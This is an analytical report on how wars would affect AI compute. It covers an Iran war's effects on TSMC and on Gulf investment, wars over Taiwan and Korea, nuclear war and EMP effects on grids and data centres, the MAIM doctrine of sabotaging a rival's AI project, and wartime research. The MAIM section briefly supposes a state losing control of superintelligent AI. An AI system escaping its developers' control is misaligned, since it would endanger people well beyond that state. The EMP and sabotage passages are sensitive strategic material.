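TSMC's sales grew faster as the closure went on. In April, its revenue was 17.5% higher than a year earlier, and in August it was 53.3% higher (TSMC, 2026). In October it was 59.7% higher, reaching a monthly record of NT$587 billion (EconoTimes, 2026). A wafer spends about three months in a fab, so most of the chips sold in August and October went into production after the war began.

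Revenue can also rise because prices do, and October's figure includes chips for new iPhones. But TSMC's costs don't show much sign of the war either. In April the company warned that more expensive chemicals and gases might reduce its profits. Its gross margin was 66.2% in the first quarter and 66.4% in the third, even though it was starting production on its new 2-nanometre process, which lowers margins at first. The third-quarter figure comes from *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), which also reports that TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. In April the company had planned to spend at most $56 billion.

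The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026) reports that the server maker Hon Hai (Foxconn) also had record revenue in October, and that the combined revenue of Taiwan's 150 largest listed companies was up 54% from a year earlier. Without the war, output might have grown faster, but shortages of fab capacity and memory were already limiting it. Epoch AI's prediction about fabs has held up well, even though the closure lasted far longer than the six weeks Epoch had seen when it made the prediction.

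These figures are weaker evidence about data centres, because they show that customers kept buying chips but not where they installed them. If companies cancelled projects in Europe or Asia and sent the chips to the United States instead, TSMC's sales would look the same.

### Data centres and money in the Gulf

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres interrupted customers' services, though neither those sites nor Oracle's were AI data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Its developers planned more than one gigawatt of power capacity at first and five gigawatts eventually. Epoch AI thought physical damage was less likely to stop such projects than the belief that the Gulf would remain dangerous after the war.

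Losing one of these sites would set world compute back very little. A gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips along with their cooling and other equipment. If the chips are Nvidia's Blackwell processors, that is roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The industry now sells that much compute about every ten days, if chip sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The site's owner would be set back much more, because it would need about two years to build a replacement of that size.

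Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. The Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's economic output, and Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States. Losing the full 10%, with no replacements built elsewhere, would set back a compute stock growing 2.5-fold a year by only about six weeks.

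Epoch AI suggests that companies wanted to build in the Gulf partly to win over investors. The sovereign wealth funds of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and the Gulf's AI investments reportedly total $300 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to offer. He wanted the company to seek some of it despite his reservations about enriching dictators.

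Epoch AI considered this money the most exposed part of the supply chain, since it comes largely from oil and gas. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait. In April, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could still export more than 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid it. Gulf investors might also have turned to safer assets, although both countries said in March that they had no plans to change their strategies.

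The pressure on their finances had probably eased by autumn. In mid-October the Middle East was exporting slightly more oil than before the war, counting all routes, and prices were high. But Qatar depends more on gas, and Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia that month showed that the fighting could still spread.

The compute buildout as a whole could continue without Gulf money. Epoch AI puts the Gulf's investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion. Most of that spending comes from the profits of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and from bond markets. If AI companies lost $50 billion of a $1 trillion budget and bought 5% fewer chips, compute would be less than two weeks behind schedule after a year.

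Companies that depend on outside investment had more to lose. In April, Epoch AI thought the war could affect the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A leading AI company could therefore still raise that much nine months into the war, although the total doesn't show how much Gulf investors bought or held back. If one company had failed to raise the money, its rivals could have bought the chips instead, and the shortfall would then have delayed that company more than AI progress worldwide.

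### Where the ability to pay stops helping

High margins protect a chipmaker as long as someone is willing and able to sell to it. In the Iran war, chipmakers lost one of their suppliers but could nearly always buy from others. The United States had helium to sell, its ships could cross the Pacific, and the ports of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stayed open.

An export ban removes that option, because foreign buyers can't legally get the material at any price. Russia's export controls and China's ban did little damage to chipmakers, who could still buy from the United States. But those purchases have made Asian fabs dependent on American helium, much as they once depended on Qatar's. A war that closed the Pacific routes, or an American decision to keep the gas at home, could leave them short of helium. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off all its imported materials and fuel at once.

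A fab can survive a cut-off if its stocks last until it finds another source. South Korea's helium reserves covered about the first four months of the war, and Asian buyers had turned to American helium by about the time those reserves ran out. Taiwan's LNG reserves last less than two weeks, far too little time to build new power stations or change fuels. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so if a war in Europe stopped its production, TSMC could not buy new ones at any price.

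A fab whose supply of a material is cut off has to make its remaining stock last. Chipmakers can recycle some helium and redesign some steps to use less, but this takes time. If a cut-off held world chip production to 40% of its earlier rate for six months, a compute stock that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would end up nearly four months behind its earlier trend. The industry might make up part of the delay once deliveries resumed, because the fabs would be undamaged.

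## War between great powers and nuclear war

The wars described so far would each strike one region or cut off particular supplies. A war between the United States and China could damage fabs, data centres, power grids and shipping at once. If Russia and Europe joined the war, few industrial countries would remain intact to help with repairs.

### How the damage grows

The table divides wars into four levels. Its entries are rough judgements, because no great powers have fought each other directly since AI came to depend on these factories.

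| War | Fabs | Data centres | Power and trade | Skilled staff | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited regional war | Safe unless the fighting reaches Taiwan, South Korea or Japan | Nearly all keep running | Local shortages, with other trade routes open | Most stay at work | A short pause, or a slowdown of two to three years if Taiwan's fabs burn |
| Long conventional war with strikes on homelands | Taiwan's closed or destroyed, Japan's and South Korea's at risk | Some damaged, most intact | Repeated blackouts, little trade across the Pacific | Conscription, evacuation, some deaths | A lasting slowdown, perhaps five years or more |
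| Limited nuclear use | As in the conventional war around it, plus closures | Many idle, some damaged | Regional blackouts, shipping at a standstill | Flight from cities | From a pause of months to a slowdown of many years |
| Large nuclear exchange | Most destroyed or unable to operate | Most destroyed or without power | Grids and world trade collapse | Deaths on a scale that breaks up the workforce | Loss of the industry, probably for decades |

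Regional wars differ widely in their effects on compute. Chip output rose during the Iran war, whereas losing TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would set compute back two to three years. A war in Korea would fall somewhere in between. Without South Korea's memory factories, Nvidia could have plenty of processors but too little memory to finish them. If other factories could supply a fifth of the usual memory for two years, the setback would be about 1.7 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expect that sanctions after an invasion of Taiwan would shut down most AI chip production even without a larger war.

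In a long conventional war, most American data centres would probably survive, because there are many of them and they are far from China. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks and damage to the grid could still shut down many data centres for a time. The main chip factories are fewer and more exposed, since Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all lie within range of China's conventional missiles. The war would also cut American companies off from Chinese gallium and rare earths just when they needed to build new factories. Chipmakers and equipment makers use these materials, and China refines most of the world's supply.

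Suppose such a war began at the end of 2026, destroyed a fifth of the 50 million H100-equivalents sold by then and stopped all chip production for three years. Suppose production then recovered to 30%, 60% and 100% of its prewar rate over the next three years, as in the milder Taiwan example. By the end of 2032, factories would have made 76 million more H100-equivalents. If chips last five years, these would be the whole stock, because every prewar chip would have worn out. Compute would be about five and a half years behind a stock that kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The chips destroyed in the war don't add to this delay, because they would have worn out by then anyway.

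The effects of limited nuclear use are the hardest to judge. A few weapons fired at warships or remote bases might not damage any fabs or data centres. But many people would leave the cities, insurers would stop covering ships, and governments would take over transport and fuel. If the fighting stopped within weeks, engineers could return to undamaged factories and the delay might be a few months. If it continued, the nuclear attacks would add to the losses of a long conventional war.

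A large nuclear exchange would destroy far more than the AI industry. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that a large Soviet attack would kill 70 to 160 million Americans, out of about 220 million. The American and Russian arsenals have shrunk greatly since then, but they could still destroy every major city in both countries. Chip engineers and AI researchers mostly live in or near big cities. Any data centre that escaped damage would lack dependable power, spare parts and customers.

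### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere causes no blast on the ground, but its electromagnetic pulse can reach an area about the size of the contiguous United States. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* says it is safe to assume that such weapons and large-scale cyberattacks would greatly delay AI in both China and the United States, but the evidence for that is weaker than the commenter implies.

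The pulse has three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3. E1 arises when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. It rises within 2.5 nanoseconds and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst location on the ground, according to *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body. Cables act as antennas for E1 and carry a surge into connected equipment, so E1 can damage electronics directly. E2 is about 500 times weaker than E1 and resembles a nearby lightning strike. EPRI found that it posed no threat to high-voltage equipment.

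E3 lasts from a second to several minutes and reaches only tens of volts per kilometre. At 35 volts per kilometre, the voltage across a server one metre wide is 0.035 volts, far too little to harm a chip. Along a 200-kilometre power line it adds up to 7,000 volts, enough to drive a strong, nearly steady current through the transformers at each end. This current can overheat the transformers and destabilise the voltage across a region's grid, much as a severe geomagnetic storm can. E1 could therefore damage a data centre's equipment, and E3 could cut off its power.

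EPRI spent three years studying the effects with 63 American utilities. In laboratory tests, the devices that control substations withstood the radiated field better than expected, but surges through their cables made them fail at lower voltages than expected. The simulated surges were also larger than expected. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately strong E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about 5% of the digital relays that protect transmission lines. The E3 pulse could black out several states, but EPRI did not expect it to cause widespread damage to large transformers.

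According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the grid should then recover about as fast as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities have protected their equipment against E1. In 2019, however, a retired engineering professor told the Senate that no regulation required civilian companies to harden their systems, and that some utilities were waiting because future rules might make early work obsolete. EPRI was also unsure how damaged relays would behave in a real event, and it had not yet studied power stations.

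A commission set up by Congress was more pessimistic. It tested servers, internet routers and mobile phones, and warned in 2008 of possible long-term, catastrophic consequences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Some reports have claimed that a pulse could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. Horton told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that EPRI's research did not show that. But OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objects that EPRI assumed too weak an E3 field and left out Soviet test data. EPRI used 35 volts per kilometre, while the American infrastructure agency CISA (2019) tells planners to use 85, which would drive about 2.4 times as much current through the same line.

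Full-scale data on the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions come from a few tests more than sixty years ago. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power equipment. The American government has not released all of its observations, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Applying the IEC SC 77C Standards*. Electronics and grids have also changed so much since 1962 that the old results are hard to apply. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) describes the grid's vulnerability as unknown because there are too few test data.

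Together, the tests make a regional blackout plausible, but its length remains uncertain. They give little support to the claim that most electronics across a continent would fail. Testers can show that a surge breaks a particular relay, but a national estimate also requires knowing how many relays would receive that surge, which of them matter and how fast crews could replace them.

None of these tests covered a modern AI data centre. Its copper power cables and cooling controls could pick up the pulse, though its optical cables would not. CISA advises operators of critical data centres to install shielding of at least 30 decibels, which reduces a field about 32-fold. At the worst location, that would still leave a field of about 1,600 volts per metre inside the shielding but outside the equipment's own metal cases.

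In an extreme case, a pulse could destroy every AI chip in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI compute. If the world's stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, it would fall back to its size about 17 months earlier. If fabs elsewhere kept expanding on schedule and builders could repair the data centres fast enough, then a year later the stock would be four to five months behind where it would otherwise have been. A pulse over East Asia could do more lasting harm by shutting down the fabs, but to stop them for long it would have to damage their machines as well as cut their power. A state that used such a weapon would also risk nuclear retaliation, which could easily do more damage than the pulse.

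### What bombed cities can teach about recovery

Japan's cities recovered well from the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical target. In 2002, the economists Davis and Weinstein examined whether the bombing had permanently changed the relative size of 303 Japanese cities. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to estimate how much of each city's wartime growth or decline the bombing had caused, and then looked at the city's growth from 1947 to 1960.

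Davis and Weinstein estimated a coefficient linking a city's later growth to its wartime decline. A coefficient of zero would mean the losses were permanent, and −1 would mean cities regained exactly what they had lost. The estimate was −1.05. When they also allowed for prewar growth trends, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city had regained its old place among cities within 20 years.

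The atomic bombing killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's population, yet the city returned to its prewar growth path, a little later than most bombed cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses records for individual city blocks and finds that Hiroshima's ruined centre was again its main business hub within five years. The centre's natural advantages do not explain this recovery, which suggests that people returned partly because they expected others to return. But Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic conditions in the hardest-hit parts of Tokyo decades later.

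Industries also recovered. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) examined eight branches of manufacturing in 114 cities to test the theory that a big enough shock pushes an industry past a threshold, after which it settles permanently elsewhere. For example, a city that lost most of its machinery makers might never attract them again because the suppliers and workers had gone to a rival city. Davis and Weinstein found no such thresholds. Cities typically regained their share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before.

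These studies measure each city's share of the national total, so they do not show how quickly the total recovered. If bombing had halved every city's population and none had regrown, the shares would have stayed the same. Also, about 80% of the cities studied, with 37% of the urban population, were virtually untouched, so the bombed cities could draw workers and materials from the rest of Japan, with which they shared a government and a currency.

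After the Second World War, national output in Japan and West Germany took about a decade to recover. Japan's output per person fell by around half between 1940 and 1945 and did not pass its wartime peak until the mid-1950s. West Germany took about as long. From 1950 to 1973, Japan's economy grew by roughly 9% a year and West Germany's by roughly 6%, and both countries ended up far richer than before the war. If chip production stopped for a decade, compute would be about ten years behind when the factories reopened, even if a strong boom followed.

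Even that recovery had advantages that an AI industry might lack. West Germany had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the losses from bombing. Most skilled workers in both countries survived. The United States was intact, and both countries could get food, fuel and machines from it and copy the proven methods of its factories. After a war that devastated East Asia, North America and Europe, no outside country could supply EUV machines or teach others how to run a leading-edge fab.

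A supply chain with single suppliers recovers only as fast as its slowest essential part. Suppose it has five irreplaceable suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of working again five years after a war. The chance that all five will be working by then is only 33%. In postwar Japan, by contrast, a city that lost one workshop could usually buy from another. New residents could also repopulate Hiroshima, but newcomers could not quickly replace a team that had spent decades learning to build EUV machines.

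Having suppliers on several continents protects the industry against some wars. A conventional war between the United States and China might leave ASML in the Netherlands unharmed, and its machines could equip new fabs in America or Europe. The Japanese experience is a reasonable guide to such a case, because the survivors would have people, equipment and trading partners, but not to a war that closes trade routes for years. Even an intact Dutch factory cannot finish a machine without parts from abroad.

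A large nuclear exchange would also threaten the food supply. Fires could lift soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than two billion people could die of hunger after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The size of the effect is disputed, and modellers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found in 2018 that most of the soot from an Indian–Pakistani war would not rise high enough to cool the climate for long. Hunger could affect chipmaking because Japan grows less than 40% of the calories its people eat and Taiwan only about a third, so their engineers could go hungry even if the war damaged no fabs.

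The Office of Technology Assessment described recovery from a nuclear attack as a race to get production going before survivors' stocks ran out. If they failed, the economy would shrink further and might not recover for a very long time. Similarly, to sustain AI hardware, countries would have to have new leading-edge fabs ready before the last prewar chips wore out, perhaps five years into the war. Those countries would need food, fuel, hospitals and ordinary factories far more urgently.

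The industry might restart on older processes, which need simpler machines and fewer foreign suppliers. The chips from each wafer would then provide much less computing power and use more electricity per computation. Surviving copies of AI models and written descriptions of methods would save developers from redoing some of their work. Even so, a large nuclear exchange would probably delay advanced AI by at least a decade, and in the worst case it might never be developed.

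### Sabotage to stop a rival

A state might also attack AI infrastructure to keep a rival from gaining an overwhelming lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, predicts such attacks. It defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of it, because the rival might then develop weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless. Other states would also be in danger if the rival lost control of the AI.

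Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert disruption and turn to physical attacks only if those failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this standoff might arise by default and states could hold back their own projects to avoid provoking an attack.

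Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disables the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but 910 if the chance is only 10%. A race to advanced AI lacks the restraint that the threat of retaliation provides. If the leader succeeds and keeps control of its AI, the follower is too weak to strike back, and if the leader loses control, both suffer.

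Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list other conditions of nuclear deterrence that MAIM does not meet. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a state may never find a clear moment to act. A state whose project is sabotaged may also be unable to tell who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, but it depends on stopping a project in advance. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

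They also propose a definite red line, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They argue that states need not draw every other line precisely, since the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. This is a fair answer to the demand for exact rules, but it is less convincing for AI research, where automation is spreading gradually and an outsider could not easily see when people had stopped contributing.

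AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines that difficulty. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised American officials. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. If each side feared an attack based on such a mistake, both would have reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they want states to agree on inspections.

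Critics also doubt that a state would carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American policy document of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance. Mazarr adds that a state could reach superintelligence before the attack came and then block it. Three other objections in the debate concern whether sabotage would achieve anything:

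- A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat may not persuade it to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down, because it would have to spend money and time on protection.
- The owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest sites are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
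- Sabotage requires a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a key assumption and examines how the proposal would have to change to work as deterrence.

The compute figures support the doubts that a limited attack would achieve much. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year was 40% of its present size a year ago, so sabotage would have to destroy 60% of the world's AI chips at once to set compute back by a year. Surviving fabs would start replacing them immediately. An attack on one company would delay AI even less. If its closest competitor were three months behind and kept working, the world would reach the next milestone about three months late. Sabotage could cause a longer delay if it continued for years, stopped chip production or made every leading developer slow down.

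An attack could also start a war that did far more damage than the sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when the prospect of advanced AI might tempt a state to fight, to secure AI's advantages or deny them to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Mazarr considers the temptation to fight weaker than Hendrycks and his co-authors do, because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a rival becomes unbeatable.

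Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and favours dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure so that an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Protection would shorten the delay caused by any attack, but it would also weaken the threat of attack that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on to prevent a race.

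## What war does to research

Even a war that left every fab and data centre intact would affect AI research. It would cut researchers off from colleagues in enemy countries and move some to military work, but it might also persuade governments to spend far more on AI. The two world wars provide good evidence of both effects, though mostly from other sciences.

### How the First World War divided science

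The First World War slowed the spread of research between countries. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how long foreign journals took to reach Harvard, using the date stamps that librarians put on each issue. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the division by boycotting colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

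To measure the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way. Scientists who refused to cite their enemies out of patriotism would probably have stopped citing the older papers too, so it seems that they did not know about the newer ones.

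The main test compares scientists who had relied on different countries for the best work in their field. American biochemists had relied on research from enemy countries, and American biologists on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the best foreign work also produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and fewer of the new scientific terms they introduced appeared in later American patents.

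Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Output also fell by 5 to 15 times as many papers among the more productive half of scientists as among the other half.

This is strong evidence that isolation itself slows research. The results held when Iaria and colleagues compared only scientists in the same camp and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing poison gas. Obituaries showed that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. But the method cancels out anything that affected all scientists equally, so it cannot measure how much the war harmed science overall.

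If AI methods improved 30% more slowly during a four-year war, they would end up 1.2 years behind. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that methods normally improve threefold a year, and that compute still doubled every year of the war. AI as a whole would then be about nine months behind.

The loss from isolation alone would probably be smaller than that. Researchers can now share papers across borders in seconds, and the leading AI companies already hide their best methods from each other, so they have less to lose than the biochemists did. American and Chinese developers would still lose any research that the other country stopped publishing. Ties between allies might largely survive. Iaria and colleagues found no significant fall in output among scientists who had relied on research from other countries in their own camp.

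### When war pays for research

During the Second World War, the US government funded research on a larger scale than ever before. The engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research in June 1940, and a year later it grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects the records of the OSRD's more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share. The OSRD's projects included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early work on the atomic bomb.

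Gross and Sampat compared clusters, each a single technology field in a single county, by how many of their wartime patents came from OSRD research. Before 1940, clusters that later received more OSRD funding had grown at similar rates to those that received less. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with no funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar level.

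Some of this growth came from researchers and companies leaving other places for the successful clusters, as Gross and Sampat acknowledge. But they also found that after the war, American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded. That suggests the country as a whole gained, although the foreign data came from Britain and France, which the war had damaged far more than the United States.

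The OSRD also avoided a mistake of the previous war, when governments took scientists out of their laboratories. Its contracts with universities and companies kept scientists doing research, although many moved to new university laboratories in other parts of the country. A government that conscripted AI researchers into ordinary military jobs would repeat the earlier mistake.

### Did computing improve smoothly through the wars?

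Electronic computers came partly out of this wartime effort. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate firing tables for artillery. In Britain, engineers built Colossus to help break German ciphers. War production also made parts cheaper and better. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an influential computer built in Princeton after the war relied on the 6J6, a vacuum tube that factories had mass-produced for the armed forces. These tubes were often more reliable than expensive ones sold as especially long-lasting.

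But the war also held back some computing. The German government declined to pay for an electronic successor to Konrad Zuse's Z3, the first working programmable computer, and Allied bombs later destroyed the Z3. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so most computer designers could not learn from it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that none of this had much effect on the overall trend. He told Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, that the amount of computing a dollar can buy had followed a "smooth progression for 110 years", and that neither world war nor the Great Depression had visibly affected it. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil starts the chart in 1939 but says that rough figures for older machines extend the trend back to the 1880s. If he is right, a war today might not delay AI much either.

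The most careful long series contradicts him. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of computing from clerks working by hand in 1850 to the computers of 2006. The cost hardly fell before 1945 and then fell extremely fast, with the most likely turning point in 1944. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, estimates more prewar progress but also finds that it sped up during the war. Even the figures in Kurzweil's *SingularityisNear Appendix* show a faster pace by mid-century.

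| Series | Before the Second World War | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, cost of computing | No clear trend | Halved about every 18 months from 1945 to 1955 |
| Moravec, speed of computing | Doubled about every four years from 1900 to 1940 | Doubled about every two years from 1940 to 1980 |
| Kurzweil, computer power | Doubled every three years early in the century | Doubled every two years in the middle of the century |

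The Second World War appears in the record as an acceleration, but this does not prove that the war caused it. Vacuum tubes had been in radios for decades, and the American physicist John Atanasoff demonstrated a small electronic calculator in 1939, so electronic computers would probably have arrived soon even without the war.

The older data are also too poor to show whether the First World War or the Depression interrupted progress. Nordhaus found figures for 32 devices from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. If computing power had been doubling every three years, as Kurzweil thinks, and then stopped improving for the four years of the First World War, machines would have ended up 2.5 times less powerful than if the trend had continued. Errors of a factor of three could hide that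 gap.

Even a perfectly smooth curve would tell us little about the supply of AI chips, because it tracks the best machine of its time rather than the number of machines. ENIAC was a single computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Its builders assembled it by hand in Philadelphia from parts made in American factories that no enemy could reach. Ordinary calculators were also fairly simple to make. Nordhaus estimates that, despite the First World War, manufacturers produced 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920, more than six times as many as in the previous decade.

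AI depends on millions of chips a quarter from a supply chain that no single country controls. If the fabs were gone, engineers could still design better chips, but *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that they could make them only by hand, in small and increasingly expensive batches. A laboratory in the 1940s could change the course of computing with one machine, but a few excellent chips would not be enough to train a frontier model.

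### Would mobilisation speed up AI?

Government money would probably do less for AI today than it did for research in 1940. Before the war, the US government had funded very little research outside agriculture, so the OSRD filled a large gap. The OSRD spent $9 billion over the whole war, whereas capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 prices, and AI companies now raise more than that from investors. If war had closed the main fabs, extra money would mostly push up the price of the remaining chips.

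A government could help more by using its legal powers to reserve surviving fab capacity for AI, speed up approval of new power stations and merge rival projects. In the earlier example of a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs, compute was 2.4 years behind at the end of 2029. If the leading company received its rivals' chips and ended up with 2.5 times as much compute, as in the fictional Taiwan simulation described earlier, it would make up one year of that delay.

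The armed forces would also want chips, to analyse intelligence, find weaknesses in enemy software and control drones. If they took half of the merged company's chips, the company would lose about nine months of the year it had gained. But they might not need to take any chips from research. In Gan's scenario, the leading company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, so the government could requisition that first, provided it replaced the lost revenue.

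A merger would also bring together researchers who now keep their work secret from one another. AI companies probably repeat many of each other's experiments, which a single project could avoid. The OSRD chose to develop radar largely in one central laboratory because the problem was hard to divide. The finding that access to the very best research matters most is another reason to put the strongest teams together. But a single project would pursue fewer ideas at once, and the merger could delay research by months while teams combined their software and argued over priorities.

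Military needs might pull research away from advanced AI altogether. During World War II, the OSRD accepted projects that could help win that war, and it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for future wars. Leaders who expected advanced AI within a year or two might give it priority, as the OSRD did with the bomb. If they thought it was ten years away, they would probably spend the money on better drones and cyberweapons, and some of that work would do little for general AI research.

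Few forecasters have tried to weigh these effects directly. In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money prediction market on whether military research would outweigh the disruption to chip supplies, traders put the chance that war would bring AI sooner at 18%. A market this small is weak evidence, but one commenter reasonably argues that the war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the disruption. Fabs take years to replace even after a short war, while emergency funding might end with the fighting. Gross and Sampat's clusters show that wartime research can bring benefits for decades, but those benefits would come too late to prevent a delay of a few years.

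### Losing people and gaining secrecy

AI research is concentrated in a few cities, including San Francisco, London, Beijing and Hangzhou, so one evacuation could interrupt several leading companies at once. Most researchers could work from elsewhere in peacetime, because the chips they use are often hundreds of miles away. But in a secret state project, they might have to work in guarded buildings and could not relocate as easily.

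American AI companies also employ many researchers from abroad, including many from China. In a war with China, some would go home, and the American government might bar others from secret work. In 1950, American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because they suspected him of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

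A government that trusted foreign scientists could gain from a war. Refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary were essential to the Manhattan Project. The United States might likewise attract engineers fleeing Taiwan, although their skills would help chipmakers more than AI companies.

Secrecy would slow the researchers who stayed. Security checks can take months, and strict rules may stop one team from learning what another has already tried. AI companies would adapt more easily than universities because they already limit who can see their most important methods. Smaller companies and academic researchers would lose more because they depend on what others publish.

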